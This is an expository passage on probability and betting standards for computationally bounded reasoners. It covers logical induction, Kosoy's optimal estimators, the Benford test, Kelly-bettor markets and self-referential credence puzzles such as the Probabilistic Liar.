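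Suppose the price of the day's sentence stays at eight cents. A trader can buy one ticket, wait until the deductive process settles it, however long that takes, then buy one on that day's sentence, and so on. If about one ticket in ten pays, a thousand tickets cost $80 and return about $100. Because the trader never holds more than one unsettled ticket, it never has more than eight cents at risk on digits still to be computed. It may have a run of bad luck, but its profits eventually outgrow any such run. The trader therefore exploits the prices, since its possible losses are bounded while its gains grow without limit.

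If the price stayed at 12 cents, another trader could sell tickets in the same way. The price doesn't even have to stay too low or too high, since a trader can simply wait for the days when it is. The prices must therefore tend to ten cents. (Correcting an eight-cent price would also lower its average squared error, by 0.0004.)

The argument assumes that one in ten of the digits the trader bets on is a 7. The theorem requires this for every infinite selection of days that an efficient trader could make, including selections based on the market's prices. If some quick method picked out positions where 7s are more common, the market's prices would come to reflect it.

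This finally gives us grounds to criticize the reasoner who is 91% sure, for no reason, that a remote digit is a 9. If she is this confident about one remote digit after another, an efficient trader can sell her tickets at 91 cents and pay out on only about one in ten. But she doesn't violate the criterion if she does it just once. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, for instance by setting every price on day 23 to zero. So the criterion supports ten cents as a policy for remote digits but doesn't require that price for the 87,653rd digit in particular.

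### Other things the prices learn

Several of the norms from earlier cases follow from the criterion, though only in the long run. For example, the price of each sentence converges. If it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one ticket at 40 and sell it back at 60. The bookmaker in Demski's coin example used the same strategy, but he had no guaranteed profit because he might be left with a losing ticket. Under the criterion he counts as an exploiter, because he never risks more than the price of one ticket and his gains have no limit.

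The limiting prices are also coherent. Suppose A and B can't both be true, but the limiting price of "A or B" is below the sum of the limiting prices of A and B. A trader can wait until the deductive process has shown that A and B exclude each other, then buy "A or B" and sell A and B every day, making the same profit each time. This is de Finetti's argument, except that the trader waits for the relevant theorem to be proved.

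Before the limit, her prices may be badly incoherent. On day 17 she might price B at one cent and "A and B" at 12 cents, which violates No Drop and would make the probability of A given B 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an algorithm Demski described in 2012 was already coherent in the limit. A reasoner can also easily become certain of every theorem eventually, by pricing each sentence at zero until the deductive process proves it and at a dollar from then on.

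In the more impressive results, prices reflect a pattern before the deductive process has proved the sentences that fit it. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the only way to prove this is one input at a time, by running the program. The sentences "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" are all provable and are easy to write down one after another. The price of the nth sentence on day n therefore tends to a dollar, even if the program takes far longer than n days to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

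She also learns how sentences are related before she knows which are true. On day n, the prices of the ten sentences "the digit at position Ack(n, n) is 0" through "the digit at position Ack(n, n) is 9" eventually add up to about $1 as n grows. If a series of sentences comes in groups of seven with exactly three true in each, the prices in each group eventually add up to about $3, even while she can't tell which three are true.

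The calibration theorem guarantees that if the proportion of true sentences among those she prices at about 80 cents settles down, it settles at about 80%. But it may not settle. For example, the first sentence in a series might say that one remote digit is even, the next ten that a second remote digit is even, the next hundred that a third is, and so on. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each sentence. Yet the sentences in each group are all true or all false, so her prices may look far too high after a group of a billion and far too low after the next group. For series like this, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to near her price. The guarantee is stronger if an efficient program can find out whether earlier sentences were true before she has to price the next.

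Finally, today's price of the nth sentence tends to equal the price she expects it to have later. The norm of reflection is therefore a theorem here, which Garrabrant and colleagues call No Expected Net Update. She also learns to trust her later prices. Her present credence in a sentence, conditional on her later becoming more than 95% confident of it, tends to be at least about 0.95, even if she now finds the sentence unlikely. Garrabrant and colleagues blur the 95% boundary slightly, because the result would otherwise fail for sentences about her own future credences. Her later prices come from the same algorithm, so a drug or a lapse of memory can't upset these results. For the same reason, the results don't help people decide which of their own future opinions to trust.

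### What the algorithm can't do

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds each day's prices by brute force. Nearly all of its guarantees concern what happens as n grows without limit, with poor bounds, or none, on how long the learning takes.

No version of the algorithm can remove this last problem entirely. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of a dollar if the sentence were a theorem. Anyone with this program could decide whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while also checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price is ever outside the margin after the computed day. One of these searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence tends to a limit below a dollar. But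 no program can decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic, so no program can compute those days.

The algorithm also has no means of directing computation to a particular question. If somebody offers the reasoner a bet on the 87,653rd digit and she has an hour to prepare, it gives her no way to spend the hour on that digit. Savage asked in 1967 for a theory that allows for the effort of thinking, and Good's theorem about the value of information at least compares the resources a computation uses with its benefit. Logical induction only describes how credences should develop as theorems are proved.

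A logical inductor also can't become certain of a general claim just by seeing more instances of it. Suppose a program never halts but Peano arithmetic can't prove this. For any computable function f, the price on day n of "it won't halt within f(n) steps" approaches a dollar as n grows, but the price of "it never halts" stays below a dollar even in the limit. Some people would want enough confirmed instances to bring certainty in the limit, but no computable method can provide this and also be coherent in the limit.

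### Losses that nobody pays

Logical induction resembles a betting argument, but no real money changes hands. The definition refers only to possible traders, which are programs that the reasoner may run inside her own algorithm. If the argument were about how to avoid losing money, the objection that clever bookmakers are rare would apply to it even more strongly than to de Finetti's argument.

The logical induction criterion rules out some losses that could never happen. Suppose the axioms can neither prove nor refute a sentence, and its price falls towards zero. A trader with a dollar can spend 50 cents on one ticket when the price reaches 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it reaches 25, and so on, without ever spending more than its dollar. The sentence is always true in some remaining world, where every ticket pays, so the possible value of the trader's holdings grows without limit.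 The trader therefore exploits the prices, even though it will never receive any money. Garrabrant and colleagues use this argument to prove that a logical inductor doesn't give such sentences a limiting price of zero.

This is unconvincing as a story about money, since the reasoner would lose nothing by letting the price fall. It makes more sense if exploitation is only a symptom of a fault in her prices, as Christensen and Armendt thought a Dutch book was. Here, the fault is that her price approaches complete disbelief in a sentence that the axioms never refute. In the digit example, it is that her prices don't reflect a frequency that a modest program could have used. Bets are a convenient way to describe all such faults at once, because a trader can use any efficient method for spotting a pattern.

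Garrabrant and colleagues also defend the criterion by its results. They list 17 features that people have wanted in a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They designed the algorithm to have only two of these, that a computer can run it and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and found that ten others followed. That is fairly good evidence that the criterion captures something important, particularly as Good, Hacking and Savage had asked for several of the 17 features long before. But the evidence is weaker than the number of features makes it look, because many of them hold only in the limit, which a reasoner with a real deadline never reaches.

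### Why only efficient traders count

Garrabrant and colleagues restricted traders to polynomial time partly for convenience, because combining or repeating efficient computations gives another efficient computation. They say their framework doesn't depend on this choice. Limiting traders to about n² steps would give a faster but less capable inductor.

Some restriction is necessary, however, because a trader with unlimited time could compute each remote digit before betting on it. If prices were near ten cents, it would gain about 90 cents on each ticket it bought on a true sentence and about ten cents on each ticket it sold on a false one.

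*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil 2026), a recent paper on financial markets, proves two results that help explain what is possible here. Its traders are programs that always give an exact answer, have unlimited time and pay no costs. One result is that for each such trader there is a computable series of prices on which it never makes a profit. The series is built by running the trader's program and moving the price down whenever the trader holds the asset and up whenever it has bet on a fall. For example, suppose the price starts at 100 and a trader holds one share for a day, bets against one share the next day and then stops. The price falls to 90 and then rises to 99, so the trader loses 10 on the first day and 9 on the second, for a total of 19.

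The second result, by contrast, is that for every computable price series in which the price always changes, some trader profits at every step by computing the next price and buying or selling accordingly.

Both results are consistent with the existence of logical inductors. In Svozil's first result each trader gets its own series of prices, whereas a logical inductor has to resist all efficient traders with a single series. It can do so because a program can list the efficient traders and combine them. The same method wouldn't work for every computable trader, because no program can list all and only the programs that always give an answer. The second result shows that it couldn't work, because a trader with enough time could compute a logical inductor's prices for tomorrow and profit from every change, and the prices keep changing as the deductive process settles one remote digit after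 another. Svozil's results therefore support restricting the traders somehow, but not choosing polynomial time in particular.

Svozil also restates a known theorem that resembles the definition of exploitation. An infinite sequence of rises and falls is computably random exactly when no computable trader with limited credit can make unlimited gains from it. The digits of pi aren't random in this sense, because a program can compute them all. They can be random only relative to traders who lack the time to compute them, and the ten-cent price requires this kind of randomness.

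The best defence of the restriction is probably fairness, since a reasoner's steady losses are a sign of a mistake only if the bookmaker has no more computing power than she does. Demski's choice of polynomial time fits this idea only roughly. If the reasoner can take n² steps on day n, a trader that takes n¹⁰ steps may use patterns she could never have found, and her losses to it are no more her fault than losses to de Finetti's bookmaker.

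A bounded reasoner can ask for safety only from bookmakers who are somewhat slower than she is. A trader who could compute today's prices in advance could profit by trading sentences about those prices, so a logical inductor needs more computing time than the traders it resists.

### Judging hypotheses by their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) presents a related theory that counts only the rewards an agent actually receives, not gains on paper. The agent faces one decision after another. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then learns the actual reward. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given.

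The agent has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that output a recommended option and a promised reward for each decision. The agent must meet two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis's promised rewards keep exceeding the agent's estimates, the agent must gather evidence for rejecting it by following its recommendations on some occasions. The rewards on those occasions must fall short of the promised ones by a total that grows without limit.

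Their main example again uses pi. In round t, the agent chooses either a sure reward x, which changes from round to round, or a reward of 0 or 1 equal to the binary digit of pi at position 2^t. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises exactly x. This promise is always met, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, this choice yields 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument applies to any promise below 0.5. In the limit, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of x and one half.

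So far this constrains only the agent's estimates. But the agent must not overestimate, so it has to earn that much on average. It can do this only by taking the digit when x is below one half and the sure reward when x is above it, in all but a vanishing proportion of rounds. As with logical induction, this depends on the digits being hard to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no result on whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps.

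An agent can meet both requirements by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it has. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of wealth, but every hypothesis gets a small allowance each round, so even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again. For example, hypothesis i might receive 1/(n·i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowance then adds up to infinity over time, while the total allowance paid out per round shrinks to zero.

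This agent, too, must take more time than the hypotheses it tests, but only slightly more. If the hypotheses can take n² steps, the agent can run in n² steps multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes.

The theory has its own version of the Dutch book argument. If some option guarantees a given reward in each round, and an efficient program can identify that option, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run. Suppose each day a bookmaker offers the agent tickets on a sentence and its negation for $1.20 a pair. Refusing is sure to be 20 cents better than accepting, so the agent must learn to refuse on all but a vanishing proportion of days.

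These are real losses, which makes the argument easier to accept than one about tickets that never pay. But the guarantee covers only averages. An agent that accepted the bad offer on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would lose 20 cents infinitely often, and its average loss would still shrink to zero. A trader who could collect those losses would count as an exploiter under logical induction.

The theory also doesn't imply that the agent has coherent credences. The agent estimates the reward only of the option it takes, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified requirement would restore the coherence that logical inductors have. Garrabrant had earlier found that the theories can't be combined by having an agent maximize expected utility with a logical inductor's credences, because the agent would need credences about what would have happened had it chosen differently, and it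 never gets to check those.

Like logical induction, Oesterheld and colleagues' theory gives no guidance on a single bet on the 87,653rd digit. They argue that no theory could specify the best use of ten hours on a particular computer for any problem we might meet, so they ask only that an agent learn to do well over many decisions. In the 1990s, Stuart Russell and colleagues instead called a program boundedly optimal if no other program within the same computational limits does better. That standard can apply to a single decision, but finding such a program is usually hard, and the person looking for it has limited time and computing power too.

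## Scoring guesses about unproved sentences

An accuracy argument can allow for limited computing power in the same way as logical induction does, by comparing the reasoner only with rivals who have limits like hers rather than with every possible set of credences.

Suppose that for each positive whole number k, a friend picks a random position in pi whose number has k binary digits, and asks a bounded reasoner whether the decimal digit there is a 7. Once k reaches a few hundred, no known method could find the digit in practice. She answers with a credence, and her score for each k is its squared error, averaged over the positions the friend might have picked.

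Dominance gives her almost no guidance before she learns any answers. If only the world where arithmetic holds counts, she would have to know every answer, as with the 87,653rd digit. If every world she hasn't ruled out counts, no set of credences is dominated, because she knows of no logical connection between the digits. Dominance would then allow her to be 91% sure, for each digit, that it is a 7.

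Scoring a reasoner by her worst question doesn't help either. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, points out that a credence of 1/2 in every sentence is optimal by this measure unless someone can solve the problem exactly. That credence scores 0.25 on every question. A rival with a better worst score would have to be on the correct side of 1/2 every time, so rounding its credences would answer every question correctly. MacFie therefore prefers to average the score over some distribution of questions.

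A single question also can't serve as a test, because one very short program always answers "yes", another always answers "no", and one of them must get a perfect score. Kurt Gödel discussed the claim that, for every n, some digit of pi between the nth and the n²th isn't zero. He thought that it becomes more probable as one checks more digits, and the logician George Boolos asked how far one would have to check for the probability to pass 0.999. On MacFie's approach, no score could answer Boolos's question for this one sentence, though one can score a general method that people apply to many sentences.

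### No efficient rival scores better

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gives a definition along these lines. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. A guesser P that runs in time polynomial in k is optimal if, for every other such guesser Q,

E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions of size k, and ε(k) is an allowance that shrinks towards zero as k grows. Without the allowance, a rival could win by storing the answers to a few small questions.

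If one in ten of the remote digits is a 7, and no efficient program can predict which, then a constant guess of 0.1 is optimal, with an average squared error of 0.09. Always guessing 0 gives an error of 0.10, and always guessing 0.91 gives about 0.75. So the accuracy objection to someone who is almost sure of a 7 every time for no reason is that she could have done far better with no more computation.

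Kosoy introduces the idea with a bet about a licence plate. A car passes with the number 7614829, and a friend offers ten to one that it isn't prime. About 6% of numbers that size are prime. This one is odd, which doubles the chance, and it isn't divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and then 5/4. The result is about 22% (nearer 24% without rounding), so the bet is good. The bet loses, however, because 7614829 is 271 × 28099. The example works only for mental arithmetic, since computers can test quickly for primes.

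The right guess depends on where the questions come from. A guess of 22% would be badly wrong if the friend were reading from a list of primes. But Kosoy shows that, under mild conditions, an optimal guesser remains nearly optimal on any class of questions that an efficient program can recognize, provided the class isn't too rare. If it didn't, a rival could do better overall by improving the guesses within that class and copying the optimal guesser's answers everywhere else.

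There must also be many questions of each size. If the friend asked about only one position for each k, such as 2^k, a guess of 0.1 would no longer be optimal. For each k, either "always 0" or "always 1" is perfect, and an optimal guesser has to score nearly as well as both. Kosoy uses this to prove that some problems have no optimal guesser, at least among programs that get no outside advice. Logical induction can handle one sentence a day because a trader's gains add up over many days.

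Under one version of the definition, optimal guessers exist when someone can efficiently produce questions along with their answers. For example, someone can multiply two large primes and ask about a digit of the smaller prime. The guesser tries every short program on a sample of such questions and uses the program with the lowest squared error.

In some cases the best guess is 1/2. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone picks a random secret string of zeros and ones, publishes the function's output for it along with a second random string, and asks whether the number of places where the secret string and the second string both have a 1 is odd. Kosoy proves that if the function never gives two strings the same output, a constant guess of 1/2 is optimal, even though the published information determines the answer.

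Versions of the laws of probability follow from the definition, although it doesn't mention them. If an optimal guesser gives 0.1 to "it is a 7" and 0.1 to "it is an 8" throughout, then the optimal guess for "it is a 7 or an 8" is about 0.2, and someone who keeps saying 0.3 will score worse than an efficient rival. Optimal guesses are also calibrated over any range of guesses that comes up often enough. Like the guarantees of logical induction, these results hold only in the limit. They also depend on squared error, so a critic who thinks strictly proper scores unfairly favour coherence could make the same objection here.

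### The Benford test

A year earlier, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues had proposed a narrower standard in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015). It uses a series of rapidly growing numbers. The first is 3³, or 27, and the second is 3 to the power 27, about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and probably no one will ever know its first digit.

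Every number in the series is a power of 3. Among all powers of 3, the proportion that begin with 1 is log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%, as Benford's law predicts. A program passes the Benford test if it runs within a time limit and its credence that the nth number in the series begins with 1 tends to log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

A program can pass by having that number written into it, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general test. It covers any series of provable or refutable sentences that looks, to every quick program, like the tosses of a coin with some bias p. Whichever sentences a quick program selects, the proportion of true ones among the first m must stay within

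c · k · √(log log m) / √m

of p, where k is the program's length in bits and c is a constant for the whole series. Truly random tosses would meet this condition with probability 1.

Their algorithm passes the test by simulating a debate over each possible credence. An objector names a class of sentences that includes the one in question, such as all short sentences about numbers, half of which might be true. A defender may narrow the class, perhaps to sentences about first digits, of which 30% are true. The algorithm chooses the credence that the defender, using simple classes, can best support against every objection.

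On a series of this kind, the credence with the lowest average squared error is p itself, because the Brier score is strictly proper. Passing the test therefore means being as accurate as possible in the limit. On the Benford series, that gives an error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 1/2. The test doesn't cover series that a quick program can partly predict, but Kosoy's definition does.

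### What a bettor's edge is worth in accuracy

In Kosoy's setting, an efficient rival with a better score exists whenever an efficient bettor can make money. Suppose a bettor buys S(x) dollar tickets on question x at a price of P(x), or sells them if S(x) is negative. The bettor's average profit, or edge, is

e = E[S · (f − P)].

Now use the bettor's orders to correct the guesses, by replacing P with P + tS for some number t. Expanding the square gives

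E[(P + tS − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] − 2te + t²E[S²].

The right-hand side is lowest when t = e/E[S²], and the squared error is then lower than before by e²/E[S²].

For example, suppose the reasoner guesses 0.5 for every question in an easily recognized class, and 70% of the answers are yes. A bettor who buys one ticket on each question has an edge of 0.2. Since S is always 1, the best t is also 0.2, and the corrected guess is 0.7. The squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.21. If the class makes up a tenth of all questions and the bettor ignores the others, the edge over the whole stream is 0.02 and the error falls by 0.004.

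Computing P + tS takes little longer than computing P and S, so the corrected guesser is an efficient rival to P. If P is optimal, no efficient bettor with bounded orders can keep an edge above a fixed positive amount as k grows.

The converse holds too. Suppose a rival Q has a squared error lower than P's by g. A bettor can then buy Q − P tickets on each question, and

E[(Q − P)(f − P)] = ½(g + E[(Q − P)²]),

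which is at least g/2. Kosoy proves both directions and compares them to a fact of geometry. If P is the point nearest to f on some plane, the line from P to f is perpendicular to the plane, so no step within the plane leads closer to f. De Finetti's theorem and the dominance theorem for the Brier score relied on the same picture, except that here the plane stands for the guesses that an efficient program can make.

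A small edge improves accuracy very little, since an edge of 0.01 on one-ticket bets lowers the squared error by only 0.0001. A bettor can also have an edge while being less accurate than the prices. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an event has a true chance of 0.6, the market price is 0.5, and a forecaster believes the chance is 0.9. Her expected squared error is 0.33 and the market's is 0.25, but she makes ten cents on average for each ticket she buys. Her profit shows that the price should move toward her forecast, but only a quarter of the way, to 0.6.

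### A market of Kelly bettors

The logarithmic score also links accuracy and betting. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies traders who follow the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. If a trader's belief p is above the market price m, she stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on the event. If p is below m, she stakes (m − p)/m against it. Supply and demand balance when the price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

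Suppose two traders have 50 cents each and assign an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, so the price is 0.6. The more confident trader stakes 25 cents on the event and the other stakes about 17 cents against it. If the event happens, they end up with 2/3 and 1/3 of the money. Someone who initially thought 0.8 and 0.4 were equally likely to be the right probability would reach the same figures by Bayes' rule, since 0.5 × 0.8/0.6 is 2/3. If the traders keep their beliefs, the next price will be about 0.67.

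In general, a trader's wealth is multiplied by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. Let L be the market's total logarithmic penalty after many rounds, Lᵢ the total for trader i, and wᵢ that trader's initial share of the money. The trader's share is now wᵢ multiplied by e^(L − Lᵢ). Nobody can own more than all the money, so

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

The total penalty for the market prices can exceed that of a trader who began with a thousandth of the money by at most 6.9, however long the market runs and even if an opponent chooses the outcomes.

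A reasoner can run such a market in her own head, with programs as the traders, and use the prices as her credences. A program that specializes in one kind of question can bet only on those questions, and the bound then applies to them. Suppose 70% of the answers in the class are yes, and a program that always guesses 0.7 there starts with a thousandth of the money. Guessing 0.5 scores about 0.08 worse per question than guessing 0.7, so the market price can't stay at 0.5 for more than about 84 such questions. Logical induction gives no such figure. But the reasoner must run every program on each question it bets on, and she must learn each answer before the next question.

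Kelly betting corresponds specifically to the logarithmic score. In another example from Gu and colleagues, the market gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, a forecaster gives them 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and the true chances are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. By squared error the forecaster is more accurate than the market, yet she loses 28 cents per dollar on average if she follows the Kelly rule. The logarithmic score explains this loss, because it penalizes her heavily for giving only 0.04 to the most likely outcome and so rates her as less accurate than the market.

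Gu and colleagues show that each strictly proper score has a matching bet, whose profit before trading costs equals the improvement in the score plus a term that is never negative. For the Brier score, the amount the bettor buys of each outcome is twice the difference between her probability and the price. In this example, that bet earns 14 cents on average. Their result needs only one bet, whereas Schervish's theorem connects a score with the average result of many decisions.

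### Answers that come late

These links between betting and accuracy need either a distribution of questions or a supply of answers. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a method that makes no assumptions about where the questions come from but requires the answer to each before the next forecast. The forecaster keeps a list of bettors whose orders depend on the question and vary continuously with her forecast. She combines them into one bettor, weighting each order by that bettor's total profit so far, and looks for a forecast at which the combined bettor would neither buy nor sell. If it would buy even at a price of 1, she forecasts 1, and if it would sell even at 0, she forecasts 0. Whatever the answers are, no bettor's average profit after T rounds can exceed a constant divided by √T. The logical induction algorithm finds its prices in much the same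 way, for many sentences at once.

The guarantee depends on which bettors are on the list. If the only bettor buys one ticket every time, the method just repeats the previous answer, so its average forecast almost exactly matches the frequency of yes answers. But if each answer is independently yes with probability 0.7, the average squared error is 0.42, twice that of always forecasting 0.7. A bettor who bought whenever the forecast was 0 and sold whenever it was 1 would make 42 cents a round on average. The list therefore needs bettors whose orders respond to the forecast, which Kosoy's definition allows.

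Hard computations usually take too long for this. The friend may ask a thousand more questions before anyone settles the first, and by then a Kelly bettor could have all her money tied up in open bets. Traders in a logical inductor, by contrast, can wait as long as necessary.

### Answers that never come

A bet on whether 7614829 is prime can be settled with a predictable amount of work. Kosoy contrasts this with a bet that there are no odd perfect numbers (a perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 is 1 + 2 + 3). Finding one might take longer than anyone can wait, and if none exists, no amount of checking will show it. Settling the bet by a proof means trusting the proof's axioms. A bet on the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, is even harder to settle, because the standard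 axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. A credence in such a sentence never receives a score, and MacFie leaves out undecidable sentences because bets on them have no defined outcome.

Paying bettors or scoring credences provisionally, by checking larger and larger finite parts of a claim, can give the wrong result however far the checking goes. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, give the example "Some whole number is at least as large as every other", which is false but is true of the numbers up to 100 or any other limit. They also prove that no computable scheme of payments or scores always converges to the right value if the sentences include all those with four alternating layers of "for every" and "there is".

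A market can still constrain the prices of these sentences relative to one another. In a logical inductor, a ticket on the continuum hypothesis and a ticket on its negation are together worth a dollar in every remaining world, so the sum of their prices must converge to a dollar even though neither ticket ever pays. Each price also converges, as all prices in a logical inductor do. In 2015, Garrabrant and colleagues did not know whether the algorithm that passes their general Benford test has this property.

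Betting arguments don't clearly beat accuracy arguments here, because the older dominance argument for accuracy also works world by world. It counts against credences of 0.6 in the continuum hypothesis and 0.6 in its negation, even if the question is never answered. The standard based on average scores fails because an average needs actual truth values. Dominance doesn't rule out a credence of 0.99 in the hypothesis and 0.01 in its negation. Logical induction doesn't fix a particular price either, but it does rule out prices that tend to 0 or 1.

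Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose tickets that pay according to a game. The owner of a ticket on "there is an odd perfect number" may exchange it for a ticket on the claim that a finite list of her choice contains an odd perfect number. Anyone can check that claim, so the new ticket can pay out. But someone who was 90% sure that an odd perfect number exists, and had no idea where to look, would pay almost nothing for the original ticket. The price would reflect her chance of finding an example and wouldn't test her credence that one exists.

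## A sentence about the reasoner's own credence

Suppose a friend with a perfect brain scanner tells a reasoner that he will switch on a lamp at noon if and only if her credence that the lamp will be on is then below 0.5. Let B be the statement that the lamp will be on. B is true exactly when her credence in B is below 0.5. If a known program computes her credences, logicians can construct a sentence of arithmetic with the same property. Philosophers call such a sentence a Probabilistic Liar, after the ancient puzzle about "This sentence is false". Unlike that sentence, B always has a truth value, but it is hard to say how confident she should be in B.

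In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie argued that cases like this can make it rational to break the laws of probability. Suppose her credence is 0.5 in B and 1 in not-B. Since 0.5 isn't below 0.5, B is false. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 for B and 0 for not-B. No other credences score as well, because a higher credence in B would be further from the truth, and a lower one would make B true and be more than 0.5 away from it. Coherent credences have the same error for not-B as for B, so their best total is 0.50, at (0.5, 0.5).

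| Credences in B and not-B | Score if B is true | Score if B is false | Score she would really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ordinary accuracy dominance compares credences within each of the two middle columns, and (0.25, 0.75) is more accurate than (0.5, 1) in both. But the reasoner can't move from (0.5, 1) to (0.25, 0.75) without changing columns, because a credence of 0.25 in B would make B true.

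Decision theorists already restrict dominance arguments for this kind of reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, practising for a driving test is worth 10 to a learner if he passes and 2 if he fails, while not practising is worth 15 if he passes and 7 if he fails. Not practising is better by 5 whether he passes or fails. But the learner knows he will pass only if he practises, so he is choosing between 10 and 7, and he should practise.

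If she is coherent, she also can't know her own credence in B. If she knew it was below 0.5, she would know B was true, so her credence should be 1. If she knew it was 0.5 or more, she would know B was false, so her credence should be 0. Caie blamed the laws of probability for this. According to PhilPeople's summary of her 2015 paper, Catrin Campbell-Moore replied that the laws are not to blame, and that Caie's own way of judging accuracy leads to a similar failure of self-knowledge.

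Campbell-Moore also objected that Caie's result depends on the score. For example, let the penalty for a credence of x be (1 − x)³/3 if the statement is true and x²/2 − x³/3 if it is false. This score is strictly proper. A credence of 0.5 in B now gets a penalty of 1/12, since B is false, but a credence slightly below 0.5 would make B true and get a penalty only slightly above 1/24. So (0.49, 0) beats (0.5, 1), (0.499, 0) is better still, and no choice is best. All these pairs are incoherent, so changing the score doesn't restore the case for obeying the laws of probability. But it is awkward for Caie if pursuing accuracy means being nearly certain that the lamp will be off under one score and nearly certain of the opposite under another.

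### Bets that lose at any price

B is a problem for betting arguments too. Suppose a bookmaker can see the reasoner's credence in B. If it is 0.3, B is true, so he buys a dollar ticket on B from her for 30 cents and collects the dollar. If it is 0.7, B is false, so he sells her a worthless ticket for 70 cents. She loses at least 50 cents whatever her credence is.

These bets are not Dutch books in de Finetti's sense, because each would have made money for her in the other world, although she could have been in that world only with a different credence. If we count only the world that goes with her credence, everybody is open to a sure loss, and the converse theorem, that coherent people are safe, fails. The theorem holds if we count both worlds, and someone with credences of (0.5, 1) is still open to a sure loss, since she would pay $1.50 for two tickets that together return a dollar.

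Comparing the size of the losses doesn't support coherence either. Suppose the bookmaker may trade one ticket on each statement. He makes a dollar from someone with credences of (0.5, 0.5) in B and not-B, by selling her B for 50 cents and buying not-B from her for 50 cents. He makes only 50 cents from someone with credences of (0.5, 1), because her price for not-B is exactly right.

Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-referential probability*, suggests that people in this case should not bet in line with their credences. For accuracy, she suggests using one's present credences to calculate the expected scores of others. Someone with credences of (0.5, 0.5) expects them to score 0.50 and expects (0.5, 1) to score 0.75, where lower is better, so she has no reason to switch. But under a strictly proper score, anyone with coherent credences expects her own to do best, so this test rules out Caie's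 answer without singling out another. The test is also hard to apply once she notices her credence in B, because she can then tell whether the lamp will be on.

Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that a rational person should suspend judgment. That seems natural, but the friend still has to decide whether to turn on the lamp. If having no credence in B counts as not having one below 0.5, the friend will leave the lamp off, and the reasoner could work that out.

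Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar puzzle to argue against requiring logical omniscience. An agent chooses between 50 cents and a box. The box contains a dollar if the agent's program, run on this choice, takes the 50 cents, and is empty otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it would take, and therefore that the other was better. So no such agent can always take the better option.

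Their own theory avoids the contradiction because the agent never learns what was in a box it turned down. If the agent faces this choice every round, it must learn to average at least the guaranteed 50 cents, as with the sure reward in their example about pi. Since the box is empty whenever the agent takes it, the agent must choose the 50 cents in all but a vanishing proportion of rounds. This is a sensible answer about what to do, but the theory doesn't require any particular credence that the box contains a dollar.

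### A price at the threshold

Logical induction does give a credence. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a series of sentences, one for each day, each true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents. They prove that a logical inductor's prices for these sentences tend to 50 cents. If the price were below 45 cents on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would all be true, and a trader could exploit the prices by buying one ticket at a time, as with the remote digits of pi. If the price were above 55 cents on infinitely many days, another trader could sell worthless tickets in the same way.

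Garrabrant and colleagues explain the result with the example of a brain scanner that can measure your credences. A friend asks how likely you think this claim is: "At ten tomorrow, your credence in this claim will be below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, your credence rises above 80%, which gives you reason to expect the claim to be false and pushes your credence back down. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show a credence above or below it.

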